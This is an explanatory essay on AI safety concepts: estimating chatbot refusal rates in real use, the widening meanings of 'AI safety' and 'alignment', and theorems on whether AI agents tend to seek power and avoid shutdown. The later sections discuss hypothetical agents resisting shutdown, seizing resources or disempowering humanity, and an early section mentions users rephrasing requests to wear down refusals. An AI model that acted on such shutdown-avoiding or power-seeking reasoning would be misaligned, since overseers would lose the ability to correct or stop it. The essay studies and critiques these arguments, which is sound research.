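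Revising a definition can cause problems even when it is done openly. Some scholars of Latin America added a requirement to the definition of democracy that an elected government must have effective power to govern. Chile, El Salvador and Paraguay then no longer qualified, despite relatively free elections, because their armies kept control of certain matters. Collier and Levitsky regard this change as reasonable, but they note that altering the main definition also alters every qualified term built on it. They warn against "definitional gerrymandering", in which a scholar writes a new definition for each awkward case.

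A research finding needs a different kind of justification, because nobody can make it true of new cases by redefining a word. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers may transfer the result of an experiment from one population to another. In their first example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and estimate a treatment's effect in every age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can calculate it:

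P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the treatment and y the outcome, such as recovery.
- do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment, as opposed to observing people who chose it.
- z is the subgroup, here an age group.
- P stands for probabilities in the population they studied (Los Angeles), and P\* for probabilities in the population they want to know about (New York). The vertical bar means "given".
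- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of recovery for people of age z who receive the treatment in Los Angeles.
- P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are of age z.
- Σ_z is an instruction to add up the products for all the age groups.

The left side is the probability of recovery in New York if everyone there received the treatment. The researchers get it without a second trial by weighting the Los Angeles results to match New York's age distribution.

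The same calculation works for the chatbot. Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and z is the kind of request, either a single question or one late in a long conversation. P refers to the test and P\* to real use. Suppose that 60% of real harmful requests come in long conversations. The expected refusal rate is then

0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.396 + 0.420 = 0.816,

or 81.6%, compared with 93.2% in the test. If p is the share of long conversations in real use, the expected rate is 0.99 − 0.29p, so the chatbot stays above 95% only as long as fewer than about 14% of harmful requests come in long conversations.

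This result is less certain than it looks, because most of the weight now rests on just 100 test requests. By the usual approximation, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The 60% also needs evidence behind it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that writing down a probability distribution for open-ended conversations doesn't show that future conversations will follow it. A developer who took the 60% from last month's records would have some evidence for it, but a figure chosen because it seemed cautious would only be an illustration, as the 60% is here.

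Even with a reliable share, the calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the refusal rate within each kind of request is the same in real use as in the test. Pearl and Bareinboim show how such an assumption can fail. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't affect how anyone responds to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers reach a given level of proficiency at a younger age, people at the same level in the two cities differ in age and so respond differently. Reweighting by proficiency would then give a wrong answer.

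Conversation length may be a stand-in of this sort. In the test, the harmful request came after many harmless exchanges, but in real use, long conversations may come mostly from people who rephrase a request each time the chatbot refuses it. The 70% would then not carry over, because persistence matters and the test didn't vary it. The chatbot's refusals would also partly determine conversation length. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula above is wrong in a comparable case, where the treatment itself affects z.

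Researchers can't always determine which formula is right by collecting more data of the same kind, because two causal explanations can fit the same data. They have to know, or assume, why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim record these assumptions in a diagram that marks each mechanism suspected of differing between the two populations. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes a procedure that takes such a diagram and returns a correct formula whenever one exists, but can't check whether the diagram is accurate.

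Pearl and Bareinboim observe that the older literature on applying results elsewhere mostly lists threats to the transfer and seldom includes the assumptions under which it would succeed. They suggest that researchers find threats safer to mention because an explicit assumption invites criticism. But the assumption is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a result. For example, someone could test the assumption that users who persist get the same refusal rate as users who don't, but couldn't test a warning that "results may vary in practice".

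The second assumption is that the test included every kind of request that occurs in real use. Suppose that a fifth of real harmful requests are in Swahili and that the English ones divide as before. The sum now has a third term, 0.2 multiplied by the refusal rate in Swahili, which the developer never measured. The English requests contribute 0.8 × 0.816, or 65.3 percentage points. The Swahili requests could add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the overall rate is between 65.3% and 85.3%. A developer who still quotes 81.6% is assuming, without evidence, that the chatbot refuses as often in Swahili as in English.

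New kinds of request also appear after a test is finished. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One participant had seen a surge of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy change the range of harmful content online. Others also expected such shifts, but only he reported regularly updating his benchmark. Reweighting old results cannot supply the missing rate for a kind of request that nobody has tested, so the developer has to run new tests.

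## How "AI safety" and "AI alignment" acquired several meanings

Some people who work on AI safety try to prevent human extinction, and others try to stop chatbots from worsening people's loneliness. Fearnley and Habli explain this range as concept creep, the gradual widening that Haslam described in words such as "bullying". To show that the term has widened, they have to establish what it covered before, and people in the field disagree about that. Some people in the field switched to "alignment" because they found "safety" too vague, but "alignment" now has several meanings too.

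### The argument for creep

Fearnley and Habli's argument has four steps:

1. In safety science, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment.
2. Writers on AI now also use "safety" for protection from systemic injustice and existential risk. These are new kinds of harm, so the concept has crept horizontally.
3. They also use it for protection from milder harms to health, such as low mood, so the concept has crept vertically.
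4. The main cause is the technology itself, which can produce harms that older machines could not.

The paper gives three reasons for starting from safety science. Many authors regard AI safety as a continuation or a branch of that field. Engineers already apply the field's definition of safety through industrial standards, such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for cars. And people in the field broadly agree on what "safety" means. The definition covers trauma and other severe psychological injury as well as physical injury, and safety engineers have long studied how a crowded cockpit display can overload a pilot.

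The second step works best for systemic injustice, by which Fearnley and Habli mean harm to whole communities and social structures, such as discrimination in hiring. A discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit sorted the risks of AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and listed bias and labour market disruption among the societal harms. All of these can occur without injury, property damage or pollution. Some of the other evidence shows only what people wanted "safety" to mean. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, wrote in 2023 that the government's definition of AI safety should be "an expansive one", which suggests that not everyone was already using the word that way.

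Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of civilization, fits less well. Death comes first on Fearnley and Habli's list of the bodily harms that safety engineers traditionally worry about, so a machine that killed everyone would be unsafe by the old criteria. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the ability to create value and meaning, which are new kinds of harm. Extinction is the old kind of harm, but on a scale that engineers had not considered and with a new suspected cause, a machine that pursues its own goals.

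The best evidence of vertical creep is what researchers propose to test. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, want safety assessments of language models to include a mental health benchmark. Fearnley and Habli cite two other pieces of evidence that are weaker than they look. The first is a study by Qiu and colleagues in which the mental state of over 34.4% of participants deteriorated after conversations with chatbots that play characters, but the participants were computer simulations of vulnerable people. The second is a ban in the EU's AI Act on manipulation that causes "physical or psychological harm", but the wording they quote comes from the European Commission's 2021 draft. The Act that passed in 2024 requires "significant harm", a higher threshold.

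Fearnley and Habli describe benefits and drawbacks of widening the concept of safety without saying which are greater. A broader concept encourages risk managers to consider more of the ways a system can hurt people, and how those harms might combine. It may also improve safety cases, because an author who can no longer assume that everyone means physical injury has to name the harms. But researchers quarrel over who belongs to the field, and trade-offs become harder to see. If fairness is part of safety, a tester can't easily report that a change made a system fairer but more dangerous. Their neutrality is reasonable, since nobody has measured the benefits or the drawbacks. Fearnley and Habli also warn that calling everything a safety issue could make the concept "operationally meaningless", and that a strict engineering definition could miss real harms from AI.

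### Two possible starting points

Researchers who came to AI safety because they worried about extinction can accept that the term's meaning has widened and still reject Fearnley and Habli's history. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that definitions centred on catastrophe are as old as the phrase "AI safety". They cite a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was influential in the field's early years, that AI systems with badly specified goals may conflict catastrophically with human aims. The statement shows what MIRI cared about, but it doesn't establish when the phrase originated.

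Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) describe how the meaning of "AI safety" broadened in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. From the mid-2000s, discussion of AI's dangers focused on hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence, and the aim of what became AI safety was to keep them beneficial and under control. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with accidents in machine learning and treated protection from attackers as a separate though related field. As companies put AI into more products, some people kept using "AI safety" as an umbrella term for the growing list of harms. By 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments, included malicious use in its definition of AI safety.

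The choice of starting point changes which cases look like additions:

| Case | Starting from safety science | Starting from extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car kills a pedestrian | Original meaning | Later addition |
| An AI system seizes control and kills everyone | Later addition, according to Fearnley and Habli | Original meaning |
| A hiring program discriminates against women | Later addition | Later addition |
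| A chatbot worsens a user's mood | Later addition | Later addition |

Both histories can be true, because one is about the word "safety" and the other is about the phrase "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli could answer that the phrase got its authority from the older word, and that people who hear it think of aircraft and power stations. That is a fair point about how people understand the phrase, but it doesn't show that the first people to worry about superintelligence were stretching an engineering term. Existential risk is therefore an addition only relative to the history of the word "safety", while discrimination and emotional wellbeing are additions in both histories.

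People concerned with extinction risk also object to being grouped with others. *Alignment and safety part one* recalls that people used to divide the field into "short-term" and "long-term" safety. This division grouped fairness research with work on preventing car crashes, although the two had almost nothing in common, and it rested on the assumption that existential risk was far off.

### One field or several

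Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best argument for counting research on every kind of AI harm as AI safety is that the research doesn't divide neatly into work on catastrophic harms and work on ordinary ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text it learned from contained both. Researchers who study the inner workings of models, or who train them on human judgements, develop methods that apply to either problem. Some feared catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. For example, social scientists already study how misinformation distorts elections, and a permanent loss of democracy would be the extreme case. A field defined by catastrophe would have to exclude much of the work that everyone already calls AI safety, or include it only when the papers also discussed future systems.

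They also consider a narrower definition of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. This would exclude proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, because neither uses engineering methods.

Their definition of AI safety does exclude some things, as Sartori required of even the broadest concept. It excludes the question of whether a government may legitimately let a machine make certain decisions, which is about power and remains even if the machine harms nobody. It also excludes compensation for people whom AI has already harmed, which is a matter of justice, and research on using AI to improve political representation, which aims at a benefit. A single project can still belong to several fields.

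Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that the broad definition would reduce harm is less convincing. They imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by the harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first community does best because its ranking is perfect, which no definition can guarantee. Under a broad name, money could still go to whichever harm is in the news. Funders can also compare projects across fields with different names, as governments do when they divide a budget between cancer research and road safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. But they also suspect that it would not win priority on merit, so researchers who think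 extinction is the most important problem have a reason to resist the definition.

Many of those researchers would rather have separate names for separate projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on extinction risk from AI, objects when people use a name meant for that problem to cover too much other work. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, which follows Yudkowsky's use of "safe", says that "AI safety" gives people the wrong idea of the goal, because they may imagine a machine that is harmless but useless, or a rule against taking any risk. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI (2020)* praises the researcher Andrew Critch for distinguishing "existential safety" from safety in general.

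The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, offers a good analogy for this position. He asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination and find jobs for laid-off workers. Few people would take the agency's present remit to mean that discrimination is unimportant, because they would expect someone else with different expertise to deal with it. The analogy is weaker where the same method helps with both problems, as it often does in AI.

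People also have to be willing to use a separate name. When a commenter on an internet forum recommended "AInotkilleveryoneism" for the effort to avoid an AI takeover, another replied that journalists would stop taking the subject seriously.

Lin and colleagues divide the field by intention instead of severity. In their terms, AI safety deals with unintended harm, and AI security protects an AI system from deliberate attack. They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to check whether noise has changed the message. An attacker can defeat this by altering the message and attaching a new checksum. To detect deliberate changes as well, Alice needs a code that only someone with a secret key can calculate.

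In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute had earlier listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the "safety-relevant properties" of AI systems. The government said the renamed institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, serious crime and the development of chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Fearnley and Habli mention the new name only in passing, but the change shows that an institution can reverse creep in its own remit, in this case by choosing a different noun rather than narrowing the meaning of "safety".

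The new word, "security", also has more than one meaning. Lin and colleagues define it as protecting the AI system. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon endangers other people, and he attacks the model only if he has to get around its safeguards first. "Security" in the institute's name is closer to national security, so a reader who expects the institute to stop hackers from stealing models will misjudge what it does.

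### Terms taken from engineering

Some safety engineers complain instead that AI companies kept the old words but lowered the standard behind them. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". Their best example is the safety case. Traditionally, elected representatives and regulators first decide how much risk society will tolerate from a technology such as nuclear power. Engineers then write a safety case to show that a particular system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reverses this order, because it describes a robustness target that the company sets on the basis of a safety case. They also criticize proposed safety claims, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because nobody has said what counts as a catastrophe or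 how small its probability has to be.

Engineers have a scale for such limits, the safety integrity level, which specifies how often a protective function may fail when needed. At the lowest level it may fail in 1% to 10% of cases, and at the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%. In long conversations, 30 of 100 refusals by the hypothetical chatbot in the earlier example failed, so they would not reach even the lowest level if they counted as a protective function of this kind.

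"Red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security, it means staging a realistic attack on an organization to test whether its staff can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term for probing a model to see whether it will produce harmful outputs, and they then adjust the model. Khlaaf and Myers West think engineers would call this boundary testing or stress testing. A military buyer who knows the older meaning may believe someone has tested the whole organization's defences.

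These examples count against one benefit that Fearnley and Habli expect from a broader concept of safety, which is more explicit safety cases. The claims that Khlaaf and Myers West collected are less explicit than traditional ones. Khlaaf and Myers West's explanation for this change is less well supported. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of using talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk to speed up the adoption of military AI, but changed definitions don't prove that motive. Someone assessing a product with no fixed use might also use the nearest existing term, and Khlaaf and Myers West accept that safety thinking can be usefully adapted to tests of what models can do.

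A remark by the US vice president, JD Vance, shows what can happen when "safety" loses its connection with engineering. He said that the AI future is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things, such as reliable power plants. Power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering, so Vance was presumably thinking of some other kind of safety.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, shares Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to calling a model safe on its own. The paper responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, which defines the safety of an AI system mainly as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs" and includes models, filters and user interfaces in the system, but not the user. Dobbe argues that safety depends on all the parts working together, including the people, their training and the rules they follow. Leveson's gun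 was reliable but unsafe in a shopping mall. Dobbe gives the opposite case, in which an AI weather forecast used in aviation can be wrong without endangering the flight, because pilots receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

Dobbe goes too far when he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. If an unreliable forecast can be part of a safe flight, an unreliable general-purpose model can be part of a safe system for one particular job. His argument does rule out a single certificate covering every job.

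Dobbe's complaint also describes a narrowing, which concept creep does not cover. Writers on AI have added to the harms that "safety" covers, but many have narrowed what they examine from a whole system, including its people, to a piece of software. Their use of "safety" can therefore be broader than an engineer's in one respect and narrower in another.

### "Alignment", broad and narrow

MIRI had called its subject "Friendly AI". By one account from MIRI's side, it helped to introduce the term "AI alignment" because "friendly" made the work sound as if it were only about giving machines good values. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says the new term was meant to pick out the hard technical problem within existential safety, which is how to build an AI system that people can safely delegate to. Some also preferred "alignment" because "AI safety" had, according to *Who else prefers AI alignment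 to AI safety*, come to mean ethical and security concerns.

In its broad sense, alignment is the whole problem of building advanced AI so that running it turns out well. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on the problem, has used the word in roughly this way. In *AI alignment topics*, a note on research he wanted to fund, he defines AI alignment as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". The funding was narrower in scope than this definition, since he wanted projects that would advance alignment more than they advanced AI in general, and that dealt with irreversible effects on society's future rather than short-term problems.

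Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, gave a much narrower definition. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". His model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. He acknowledged that the definition was significantly narrower than some others, and he listed what it leaves out:

- The problem of working out which thing is right. An aligned AI would try to find out and might fail, as a person might.
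- Mistakes, including moral and psychological ones. If A buys apples because it believes that H wants apples, and H doesn't, A is still aligned.

This second exclusion depends on how one reads "what H wants". On Christiano's reading, A is aligned because it is trying to do whatever H wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is. On another reading, A is aligned only if it is trying to do the particular thing H actually wants, so buying apples would count as misalignment. Christiano considered this broader reading defensible but preferred his own, because the extra problems seemed to him much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He also expected an aligned AI to try to clarify H's preferences, so it could not simply guess and stop asking.

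Few definitions in the field have limits as clear as these, but they did not settle how other people used the word. Critics have complained that Christiano gave "alignment" a second meaning and that readers then confused the two. One proposal was to restore the broad meaning and give the narrow one its own name. Christiano has adopted part of this. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said what he meant by alignment, then added that one could call it "intent alignment" to be a little more specific.

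He doesn't accept that he caused the confusion. He has pointed out that a 2014 MIRI paper had already called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which describes the system's goals rather than the outcomes. He also considers the broad definition extremely bad, because almost everyone who works on AI believes their work helps it produce good outcomes. Under that definition, AI ethics would count as alignment, and so would making models more capable, if that improved the results.

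MIRI's 2014 wording only partly supports Christiano. It concerns goals, as his 2018 definition does, but it requires them to be beneficial, while his requires only that the AI try to do what its operator wants. An AI that faithfully served a swindler would therefore meet Christiano's definition but not MIRI's. At least three meanings were in circulation, and Christiano's was narrower than both MIRI's and the broad one.

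*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two words: "aimability", the ability to make an AI do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft", the study of which goals would lead to the best outcomes. It also argues that having no common word for goalcraft discourages people from working on it. In its author's informal Twitter polls, people split fairly evenly between the two as meanings of "alignment". An even split among people interested in the subject suggests that a speaker can't count on being understood, although followers of one account are not a representative sample of the field.

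Using separate terms for how to give an AI goals and which goals to give it works best if the two problems are separate. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, doubts that they are, because some goals may be easy to give an AI with one training method and hard with another. Engineers who choose a training method may therefore also be limiting the choice of goals.

### The senses side by side

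Grietzer lists six problems that some people call "the alignment problem": preventing a takeover by AI agents, understanding how an AI reasons, getting it to do tasks as specified, protecting human agency, teaching an AI what humans value, and ensuring that AI has good effects on society in the long run. He says that people who use the phrase usually have a theory about which of these matters most, and that the phrase hides the theory. For example, some researchers have assumed that an AI that learned human values would neither try to take over nor lead to a bad future. Grietzer argues that complete knowledge of someone's values is neither necessary nor sufficient for good behaviour, because people treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends want from life, and an AI could understand what people value and not care.

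The table shows how five senses of "alignment" apply to two hypothetical assistants. One works for a debt collector and, on his instructions, frightens people into paying money they don't owe. The other tries to book the flight its user wants but gets the date wrong.

| Sense | An AI is aligned if | Debt collector's assistant | Flight-booking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes | Running it turns out well for people | No | Not on this occasion |
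| Intent (Christiano) | It tries to do what its operator wants | Yes | Yes |
| Task reliability | It does the task as specified | Yes | No |
| Value learning | It has learned what people value | Unclear | Unclear |
| No takeover | It doesn't try to seize control | Yes | Yes |

Value learning is unclear because behaviour alone doesn't settle it. The debt collector's assistant may know very well that people hate to be frightened.

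These differences affect how researchers judge each other's work. According to Grietzer, many mainstream AI researchers count progress in task reliability as alignment work, while researchers who worry about takeover dismiss it as safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. He thinks both groups should say how they expect reliability to affect the risk of takeover. Their disagreement would then be about something evidence could help settle, rather than about the meaning of a word.

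Companies that sell AI models also have to say whose wishes count. In its 2026 tests, Anthropic treated refusing a harmful request as the desirable response. By Christiano's definition, a model that refuses to help a burglar is not aligned with the burglar, though it may well be aligned with Anthropic. In his sense, "aligned" is therefore incomplete without a named operator, just as "safe" is incomplete without a setting.

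Suppose the debt collector wants a licence to use his assistant, and its manufacturer writes to the city council:

1. The assistant is aligned.
2. Aligned AI is good for the people it affects.
3. The assistant will therefore be good for the city's residents.

The manufacturer has good evidence for the first statement in Christiano's sense, because thorough tests show that the assistant tries to do what its operator wants. The second statement is true by definition if "aligned" means producing good outcomes. If the council reads "aligned" in Christiano's sense throughout, the second statement is false, because the operator wants to frighten people. If it reads the word in the sense of good outcomes throughout, the manufacturer still has to prove the first statement. The letter uses "aligned" in two senses, just as the supplier's argument to the school board used "safe" in two senses.

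The same confusion can mislead the assistant's critics. After a few months, residents complain, and a newspaper calls the assistant misaligned, which is true if "misaligned" means producing bad outcomes. If the council concludes that the assistant disobeyed its operator, the council may order the manufacturer to train it to follow instructions more closely. That would make the residents worse off, because the problem was the assistant's instructions, and the council should have dealt with the debt collector.

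## Theorems applied beyond their assumptions

Theorems are easy to misapply because people often remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions. Two sets of theorems in safety research are prone to this mistake, one about whether AI systems will resist shutdown and the other about how much a published result can reveal about the people whose data went into it.

### Counting reward functions

Several writers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, have argued that highly intelligent machines will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Sceptics reply that this attributes human traits to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021.

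The theorems concern an agent in a Markov decision process, a model that consists of a list of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns at least as much reward as any other policy.

Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. It maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, so only the reward of the final outcome matters. If someone draws the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, ties have zero probability and each outcome has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. Shutting down is optimal only when it has the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. With n rooms, that probability is n/(n + 1), which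 is about 99.9% for a thousand rooms.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't need random draws. The rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same count. "Most" reward functions favour staying on in the sense that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. The paper applies this to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

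The "power" of a state here is, roughly, the average reward, over many reward functions, that an agent could go on to collect from it by acting optimally. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2. A corridor that leads to all three rooms has power 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws. Having more power doesn't always make a state worth visiting. In one small environment in the paper, moving to a state with power 3/4 is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour, while moving to a state with power 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

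### What the count leaves open

The 3/4 is a share of reward functions, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. If they want the agent to shut down and give that outcome the 10, shutting down is optimal, even though 18 of the arrangements favour staying on. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their count gives every rearrangement equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

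The result also depends on how one groups the outcomes. Each room is optimal in only a quarter of the arrangements, as is shutdown. Staying on is optimal more often because it combines three outcomes. The agent's patience matters too. If the rooms lie behind the corridor and the agent cares only about the next state, it compares the corridor's reward with that of shutdown, and staying on is optimal only half the time.

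The paper also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe all of them, and that it acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks seldom meet these conditions, and that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". But they also write that agents which maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. "Generally" here is based on a count of reward functions, but many readers will take it as a forecast about machines.

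Some of these assumptions turned out to be unnecessary. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirements that the agent act optimally and observe everything. It requires only that the agent's decision-making be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect it towards other outcomes.

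For example, suppose the agent picks at random between the two outcomes with the highest rewards. Shutdown is one of these in 12 of the 24 arrangements, and the agent then chooses it half the time. Across all the arrangements it shuts down a quarter of the time, as the optimal agent did. An agent that picks the outcome with the lowest reward also shuts down a quarter of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that always shuts down, whatever its rewards, because that program isn't retargetable.

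This brings the mathematics closer to real systems, but "most" still refers to a count of parameter settings. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest, in what they call speculation, that large-scale training would give systems different internal goals under different reward settings, and that most settings would then produce power-seeking.

### Turner's second thoughts

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and warned that it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. The note is about the post, but Turner has also written that the paper makes the same mistake, and he has added disclaimers to it. He is still proud of the paper and thinks it was well written within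 its scope.

It is a mistake to assume that a trained agent aims at reward. During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the agent, and the agent may come to pursue something else. The philosopher David Thorstad gives an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it developed the goal of collecting keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A theorem about the optimal policy for opening chests would not have predicted this.

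Because a system's reward function can differ from the goal it acquires, a count of reward functions does not directly predict how trained systems will behave. This difference does not make AI systems safer in general, since an agent whose reward function favours shutdown could still acquire a goal that gives it a reason to stay on. Years earlier, another researcher had told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Turner disagreed at the time, but later wrote that he had been very wrong to. He still thought the theorems had interesting implications for goals that a system represents internally and uses for planning.

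### From useful goals to catastrophic ones

The theorems also have a role in a larger argument, which runs from the usefulness of power to the disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that they don't support the premise this argument needs. He begins with Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad separates two claims in it and adds a stronger one:

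- **Goal realization:** some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Goal realization therefore holds for money in his case, but he wouldn't pursue money at any cost. Even fewer people would want to rule the world. The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, which evidence for the weaker claims doesn't establish.

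Thorstad calls this fault premise shifting: people use a theorem that establishes one premise as if it had established another. The established premise may, for example, concern a different goal from the required one, such as keeping options open instead of gaining power. It may also be too weak, showing that agents have some reason to pursue a goal but not that they would pursue it as far as catastrophe.

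A 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concerns trade-offs. An agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe. It will strip a region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources elsewhere, and even a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Whether this is bad for people depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where they live. The theorem takes the weights as given, and Thorstad observes that designers might simply give that region a high weight.

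Thorstad thinks the most natural use of Turner and colleagues' theorems is to support the claim that an AI system whose goals would disempower humanity will resist attempts to shut it down. That would answer the objection that we could always switch such a system off, but it assumes the system already has a dangerous goal. The theorems also cover harmless goals, which his wording leaves out. The agent in the toy example avoids shutdown merely because it prefers one of the rooms. Such an agent could still come into conflict with people who want to switch it off, so the theorems are somewhat more relevant to the danger than he allows, though they don't show how far the agent would go to avoid shutdown.

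Thorstad considers two ways to get from the theorems to catastrophe. Someone might argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take every resource it can and stop people from interfering. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who replies that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A preference for keeping options open is also weaker than a drive to keep as many as possible no matter what it takes.

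Someone might also equivocate on the word "power", arguing that the theorems show that agents seek power and that an agent with enough power disempowers everyone else. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals. They note that under a reward function that rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. An agent with that goal would seek power by switching itself off. They also say that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking in their sense would disempower others.

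### Four more objections

Thorstad has four other objections. One, the "wise fool problem", is that the models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple-minded to consider reasons against doing so. Another, "designer neutrality", is that the models assume nobody used judgement in choosing the rewards.

"Amorality" means that the modelled agents lack moral understanding or motivation. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If one shuffles the true moral values of these acts at random, three quarters of the arrangements favour harming her, but nobody would conclude that a passer-by has a three in four chance of doing so.

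His last objection is about "threat durability", meaning whether the danger would survive an easy fix. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states, in each of which the agent counts sheep. The toy example then has twelve outcomes, and staying on is optimal with probability only 3/12, or 1/4. If we trust this count of outcomes, we can make an agent harmless by offering it Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as no better than one, but then we would no longer be relying on the count of outcomes.

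The second answer is more plausible, and it affects the rooms as well. If the three rooms are so alike that they always have the same reward, the agent in effect compares two numbers, and the probability that staying on is optimal falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The theorem is still true because its count includes arrangements in which the rooms have different rewards. But its relevance to a real system depends on which outcomes that system treats as different, which a modeller can't discover by counting states.

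### The theorems as one premise among several

A defender can accept most of these objections and still find the theorems useful as a description of a default pressure. Unless designers specifically address shutdown, the rewards will probably favour staying on, and Turner and colleagues suspect that it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid bad incentives. Turner has also argued that an agent needn't be optimal to respond to this pressure. People can see that a machine would find most goals easier to achieve while switched on, so a capable machine could too.

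This is a reasonable defence, since a premise doesn't have to prove the conclusion alone. A calculation shows how much the theorem contributes. Let q be the probability that designers who want shutdown to be the best outcome succeed in making it so, and suppose that when they fail, the rewards are as good as random. Staying on is then optimal with probability

(1 − q) × n/(n + 1).

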